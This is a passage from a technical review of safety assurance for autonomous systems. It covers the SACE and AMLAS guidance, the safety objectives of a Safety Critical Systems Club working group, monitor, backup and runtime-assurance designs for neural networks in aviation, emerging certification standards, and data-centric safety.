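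Most of the changes in version 1.1 are in this stage, and they are modest. In the 2022 version, the verification log held both the planned tests and the reasons for choosing them. Version 1.1 moves these into a separate verification plan, and the log now records what the engineers did, who did it and when, what went wrong and how they fixed it. A reviewer can therefore compare the plan with the log and see which tests the team dropped or altered. The strategy must now explain how the activities together provide adequate verification. The argument pattern has a new claim that the engineers carried out the testing in a trustworthy way, supported by evidence about the process, people and tools. It also has a similar new claim for formal verification.

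### What SACE leaves out

SACE covers only work done before a system enters service. If the office's owners put up a translucent partition two years later, the ODM will be wrong, and SACE has no stage for detecting the error. An operational claim point on the ODM could make the building's managers responsible for reporting such changes, but the SACE patterns contain no operational claim points.

The process also deals with only one system at a time. It covers a robot meeting another robot in a corridor, but not the extra problems of several robots working together. It also excludes legal and ethical questions, whose answers are meant to come from outside the process as criteria for acceptable risk.

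The most serious gap is that SACE assumes somebody has already defined "sufficiently safe". Hawkins and colleagues show how hard that is by citing a consultation in which the Law Commission asked whether a self-driving car should be as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, or safer than the average driver. None of these options won majority support. Two companies could therefore follow all eight stages and produce cars with very different levels of risk, each "sufficiently safe" by its own definition.

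### The club's objectives

The third version of *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems*, by a working group of the Safety Critical Systems Club (2022), took a looser approach, listing objectives that a developer should meet without prescribing a process or a structure for the argument. The objectives cover three levels: the whole platform, such as a car; the architecture that connects its autonomous parts to the rest; and the individual computations, such as planning a route.

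One platform objective is "Acceptably safe behaviour for the platform is defined." The office robot's safe operating concept would be a natural way to meet it. An architecture objective is "Operational inputs inconsistent with training inputs are tolerated." If the robot's software had learned from pictures of solid walls, its designers would have to show that the software can cope with a translucent one. The group gives examples of how to meet each objective, but developers can choose other methods and can argue that an objective needs only light treatment in their case.

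This freedom suits a company that already has a working safety process and wants to check it for gaps. A team building its first autonomous system would get more help from SACE, which connects each piece of work to a claim in the argument. The two are compatible, and Hawkins and colleagues recommend the club's objectives as further reading. In 2022, the working group said its objectives were not yet "proven through use", although several projects had applied them. Version 4 followed in February 2024, and the Safety Critical Systems Club's *citation index*, with entries up to May 2026, lists no later version.

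Nicholson is not among the 21 people named on the first version of this guidance, by Alexander, Ashmore and colleagues (2019), or the 18 named on the second, by Alexander, Asgari and colleagues (2020), though Fenn is named on the second. But he and Mike Parsons, another of the SACE authors, edited the proceedings of the club's annual symposium from 2020 to 2022, which are listed in the Safety Critical Systems Club's *List of Papers and Articles published via the SCSC*. The 2020 volume was *Assuring Safe Autonomy*.

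### Evidence that the approach works

In 2022, the SACE authors promised to validate the process on case studies in several fields and add the details to the guidance. Version 1.1 of the guidance still refers to planned case studies, and its examples are short illustrations. *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* (2024) presents SACRED, a method for railway systems at the concept stage that draws heavily on SACE. At the club's 2024 symposium, Burroughes, Marsland and colleagues reviewed their experience of applying SACE to nuclear robotics. Two of the six authors, Hawkins and Osborne, had also helped write SACE, so the review was not independent. Adoption and experience on one project can't show whether SACE makes systems safer than another method would.

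The same problem affects safety cases in general, as Habli, Alexander and Hawkins argued after finding little evidence for them. All three later helped write SACE, so its authors knew how weak the evidence was. A useful test would give similar teams the same system, have some follow SACE and others a different method, and compare how many known hazards each team missed.

*How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists four criticisms from earlier research: too little guidance on building a good argument, confirmation bias, dependence on the regulatory culture, and poor treatment of confidence and uncertainty. SACE directly addresses the lack of guidance with its argument patterns and the treatment of confidence and uncertainty with its many assurance claim points, but it can do little about the regulatory culture.

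Confirmation bias is harder to judge. Engineers must search for hazardous scenarios and failures, and independent reviewers check some of the results. But the patterns consist of favourable claims, such as that the team has identified all the hazardous scenarios, and engineers must find evidence for these claims. None of the eight stages requires anyone to try to refute the finished argument.

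## Using machine learning inside a safety-critical system

Many autonomous systems rely on neural networks, which learn their behaviour from examples. Nobody writes the rules a network follows, so engineers cannot trace each line of code back to a requirement as they do with ordinary software. In *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*, Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023) asked whether designers can build a safe aircraft system that includes a network they do not fully trust, by surrounding it with parts they do trust. Two of the four authors worked at BAE Systems and a third at NASA's Ames Research Center. The group reasoned from basic principles and did not build or test any of the designs.

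A hypothetical landing system shows how the designs differ. A network finds the runway in camera images and calculates the aircraft's position relative to it, and the autopilot uses that position to land.

### Development assurance levels

Aircraft designers have to control two kinds of failure. Parts break at random, and engineers limit this with a target failure rate, such as less than once in a billion flight hours for a failure that could destroy the aircraft. Design mistakes are in every copy of the product from the first day. Nobody can reliably count the mistakes left in software, so civil aviation controls them through the rigour of the development process. A development assurance level (DAL) sets how strict that process must be and how much evidence is required, from A, the strictest, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for functions whose failure would not affect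 safety.

In 2023 there was no widely accepted way to work out how often a neural network would fail dangerously, and no agreed way to show that its developers had met a given level. One group had claimed in 2020 that it could calculate such failure rates, but it withheld the details of its method. Testing alone cannot establish these rates, since one aircraft would take about 114,000 years to fly a billion hours.

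### Monitors and backups

The simplest design is a single channel, in which the network's output goes straight to the autopilot. The network then has to meet every safety requirement on the landing function. Fenn and colleagues thought this might be acceptable where the requirements are minimal, but probably not where they are moderate or higher.

Designers can add a monitor that checks the network's output and, when something looks wrong, disconnects the network or marks the output as invalid. With conventional software, they might develop the monitor to level A and the complicated function only to level C, because a simple monitor is easier to verify. In the landing system, a monitor could reject any position that jumps 200 metres in a tenth of a second, but it would accept a steady, plausible position 30 metres left of the real one. Catching that error takes a more elaborate monitor, which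 is harder to verify. Disconnecting the network also leaves the autopilot without guidance, so this design suits functions whose loss is less dangerous than a wrong output.

A backup takes over when the main function is lost. Aviation practice allows a level A main function to have a level C backup if the two are independent enough. For machine learning, Fenn and colleagues considered reversing the levels, so that the trusted backup has level A. But the main function then has to detect its own failure, and they knew of little evidence that networks used for perception can do this. A network that mistakes a motorway for a runway still produces a position in the same format as a correct one.

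The backup may not need to perform as well as the network. In the landing system, it could climb away and leave the landing to the pilots. That may be acceptable once a year but not on every third approach, so designers need to know how often the network will hand over to the backup.

Combining the two designs avoids relying on the network to diagnose itself, because a separate monitor decides when to switch to the backup. The designers must then choose what to monitor:

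| What the monitor checks | What its designers need to know | Example in the landing system |
|---|---|---|
| The network's inputs | How the network responds to different inputs | Reject images that are too dark |
| The network's outputs | What counts as a safe output, without reference to the image | Reject a position that jumps |
| The surroundings, through separate sensors | Which conditions make the network unreliable | Measure the visibility in fog |

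Each option has a weakness. A monitor that checks the network's outputs can lose synchronisation with it, because the network may run on faster, specialised hardware. Giving the monitor its own sensors avoids some shared faults, but Fenn and colleagues cite Jha, Rushby and Shankar's objection that the main system's perception would probably be better equipped than the monitor's. For example, a monitor with a poor fog sensor could overrule a good camera or fail to overrule a bad one.

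The network's developers may be the ones who discover the conditions in which it performs badly, and they may be working to level C. If a level A monitor uses their list of those conditions to decide when to switch, any mistakes in the list carry over to the monitor.

### Runtime assurance

Runtime assurance is a more general form of the combined design. Trusted monitors watch a less trusted function and switch to a trusted alternative when safety is threatened. The monitors, the switch and the alternatives form a wrapper around the function, and engineers develop the wrapper to a higher level of assurance than the function.

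Fenn and colleagues found compelling evidence that this works in aviation, citing an automatic system that prevents aircraft from hitting the ground. Its designers can state the danger precisely, so the system pulls up if the aircraft's predicted path meets the terrain, regardless of why the pilot or the autopilot chose that path. It is much harder to devise a test for whether the landing network has misread an image.

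Suppose the landing function needs level A. The designers develop the wrapper to level A and hope to develop the network only to level C. Under current processes, this allocation has three conditions:

1. The network reaches at least level C, and the designers take credit for the reduction only once in the whole design.
2. The monitor correctly detects every failure condition of the network, under all operating conditions.
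3. No failure of the network can make the monitor fail.

The rule about taking credit once prevents designers from counting the same kind of protection twice. If they have already lowered the landing system's assurance level from A to C because another system on the aircraft protects against its errors, they cannot use a monitor inside the landing system to lower the network's level further.

Fenn and colleagues thought designers might be able to protect the monitor from the network's failures, for example with partitions like those used in integrated modular avionics. They doubted that a network could meet the other two conditions. Developers had no agreed method for showing that a network had reached level C, and detecting every failure is extremely demanding. As an invented example, suppose the network gives a dangerously wrong position once in 1,000 flight hours, and the autopilot is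 allowed to receive one at most once in a billion hours. The monitor can then miss only one dangerous error in a million. With figures like these, engineers could not collect enough real errors to test the monitor directly.

The monitor may also be as hard to assure as the network. Many monitors that detect inputs unlike the training data are built with machine learning, so they raise the same doubts. A monitor that checks whether the aircraft is inside its operating domain needs a complete definition of that domain, which is as difficult to produce here as it is for SACE's operational domain model. Some dangerous inputs look ordinary. If an unusual pattern of shadows makes the network fail on a normal-looking runway, the designers cannot write a check for that pattern until someone has discovered it.

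Ordinary software usually prepares the camera image before the network receives it. If the monitor uses the same prepared image, designers have to develop the preparation software to level A, because a fault in it could corrupt the input to both the monitor and the network. Large systems may also have several monitors and alternatives, and choosing between them can be a complex decision under uncertainty. If designers can specify that decision precisely, they may be able to verify it mathematically, even when a network makes it.

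### Three newer designs

Groß and colleagues proposed a design for self-driving cars that overrides uncertain values. A network might estimate the grip between the tyres and the road, along with the uncertainty of that estimate. If the uncertainty is too high, the car uses a worst-case value instead. An adaptive version tolerates more uncertainty when the situation seems less risky, because a car that always assumed the worst would be of little use. Fenn and colleagues objected that a network can report low uncertainty for a wrong estimate, so the car would not override it. Judging the risk may also require the same perception that the design is meant to make safe. They thought the adaptive version conflicted with the aviation principle of keeping a margin for unforeseeable conditions, and that small cuts in margins could accumulate across airports and air traffic control.

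Another design, by Schuster and colleagues, enlarges the boxes that a network draws around objects in an image. Engineers score a box's accuracy by dividing the area where it overlaps the correct box by the total area the two boxes cover. A box that covers exactly the left half of an object scores 0.5 and must be stretched about its centre to three times its width to cover the whole object. A box that covers exactly the left nine-tenths needs only about 1.2 times its width. Schuster and colleagues proved how much enlargement guarantees coverage for the range of scores found in training. But the proof requires a score above zero, and Fenn and colleagues pointed out that an object the network misses has no box to enlarge. The guarantee also assumes that the network performs as well in flight as it did in training.

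The third design splits the inputs between a neural network and a conventional program. Damour and colleagues applied it to ACAS-Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. ACAS-Xu can run from a huge lookup table that gives the right manoeuvre for each combination of distance, direction and speed. In the hybrid, neural networks replace most of the table, and a small "safety net" keeps the entries where the networks perform poorly. Fenn and colleagues objected that this requires a correct conventional version, which could in principle do the whole job alone. The hybrid saves memory and power, but it does not reduce the assurance the networks need, because the whole hybrid is a single channel when seen from outside and every part inherits the full safety requirement.

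Later work supports that objection but also shows that the design can perform well within its limits. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) tested it on two simplified, open-source collision-avoidance systems. In the best designs, the network reproduced at least 97% of the table and the safety net corrected the rest. The horizontal system shrank by a factor of almost 1,000 and the vertical one by more than ten, enough to fit on current aircraft computers. The researchers could guarantee correct output at every point in the table because they checked them all. But real aircraft also fly between those points, and the tables for the full systems are up to 10,000 times larger. More importantly, the method needs a complete table of right answers to check against, which nobody has for camera images of runways.

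### The authors' recommendations

Fenn and colleagues concluded that aviation's established designs remain valid in principle for machine learning, but that designers will have to adapt them to the ways networks fail. Some of the newer designs may be unsuitable for highly critical functions, and complex monitors may make any of them more expensive. The authors made three recommendations:

- Build a catalogue of designs, and combinations of designs, for systems that contain untrusted technology.
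- Develop a framework for judging whether a design suits a particular system, including how much assurance each part needs and whether hazard analysis needs new guidewords.
- Write reusable arguments for why engineers should have confidence in each design.

The framework draws on SACE's suggested guidewords, such as "erroneous but credible". Christensen and colleagues give an example of the kind of argument wanted, a GSN certification argument for the ACAS-Xu hybrid that links evidence to the objectives of a planned aviation standard.

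### Aviation rules since 2023

Two of the four authors were on the committee writing that standard, a joint project of the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE. In August 2025 the committee was working through about 1,800 comments and aimed to publish in June 2026, according to the slides in SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the standard as a draft, with publication due by 31 December and supporting information due in June 2027.

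The 2025 draft covered only networks that learn from labelled examples before they enter service and do not change afterwards, and it excluded anything above level C. A published standard would therefore give developers an agreed way to bring a network up to level C. Runtime assurance needs such a method, and there was none in 2023. The standard would not show developers how to build a monitor that catches every failure.

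The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) will similarly accept no machine-learning items at levels A or B initially, according to Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. Developers also cannot lower a network's level just because it is a small part of a larger system. To use a level C network inside a level A function, they would have to justify it by the protection around the network, the argument that Fenn and colleagues found so hard to make.

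EASA published its first proposed AI regulations in November 2025. Comments closed in March 2026, and in September the agency had yet to respond to them, according to Ryan (2026) in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will apply the general rules to individual parts of aviation. The draft guidance that EASA (2026) released in June covers more kinds of AI, including reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and explores operations with no human present. However, the agency said in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that its proposed regulations would initially limit how critical an AI system can be and would bar safety-related systems from learning in operation.

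American regulators started with a specific product. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for its manufacturer, Collins Aerospace, describe a small neural network that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots. The Federal Aviation Administration and Collins agreed on what evidence would show that it meets the rules. The function is only level D and the pilot can ignore its advice, so the agreement offers little guidance for a network that lands the aircraft.

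### Assuring the network itself

However good the wrapper, developers still need evidence about the network. York's AMLAS guidance, which Hawkins, Colin Paterson, Chiara Picardi, Yan Jia, Radu Calinescu and Habli published in 2021, organises that work into six stages. Like SACE, it pairs the work with argument patterns in GSN. The office robot from SACE can serve as an example:

1. **Scoping.** The engineers take the safety requirements that the system's designers have given to the learned component, such as detecting people in the robot's path.
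2. **Safety requirements.** They turn these into requirements that they can test on a model, such as how often it must detect a person and in what lighting.
3. **Data.** They specify and collect data for training and testing, and justify that the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Pictures taken only in bright corridors would not be enough.
4. **Learning.** They train the model and test it as they develop it.
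5. **Verification.** They check the model against its safety requirements, using data that its developers have not seen.
6. **Deployment.** They put the model into the robot, test it there and plan for its mistakes in operation.

Nicholson is not one of the authors, but he was to host a conference tutorial with Hawkins and Habli on the assurance of machine learning, according to the University of York's *Events* page.

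### Data as a source of hazard

Data can make a system dangerous even without machine learning. If a navigation database gives the wrong position for a runway, a correct program will guide the aircraft to the wrong place. Nicholson and Alastair Faulkner wrote *Data-Centric Safety*, a book on the safety of systems that depend on data. The designs above have this problem too, because a level A monitor that compares the network's position with a faulty database could reject a correct answer.

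After an accident, investigators need data on what an automated vehicle detected and what it did. The company that holds the records may also be liable for the crash, so investigators need a reason to believe that nobody has altered them. Budel, Alhabib, Nicholson and Yadav addressed this problem in a 2023 paper, listed by dblp, on VINCY, a tool that checks the integrity of incident data. It uses smart contracts, which are programs that run automatically on a blockchain, a shared record that is hard to change. Protecting data this way does not correct errors made when it was recorded, such as a sensor missing a pedestrian.
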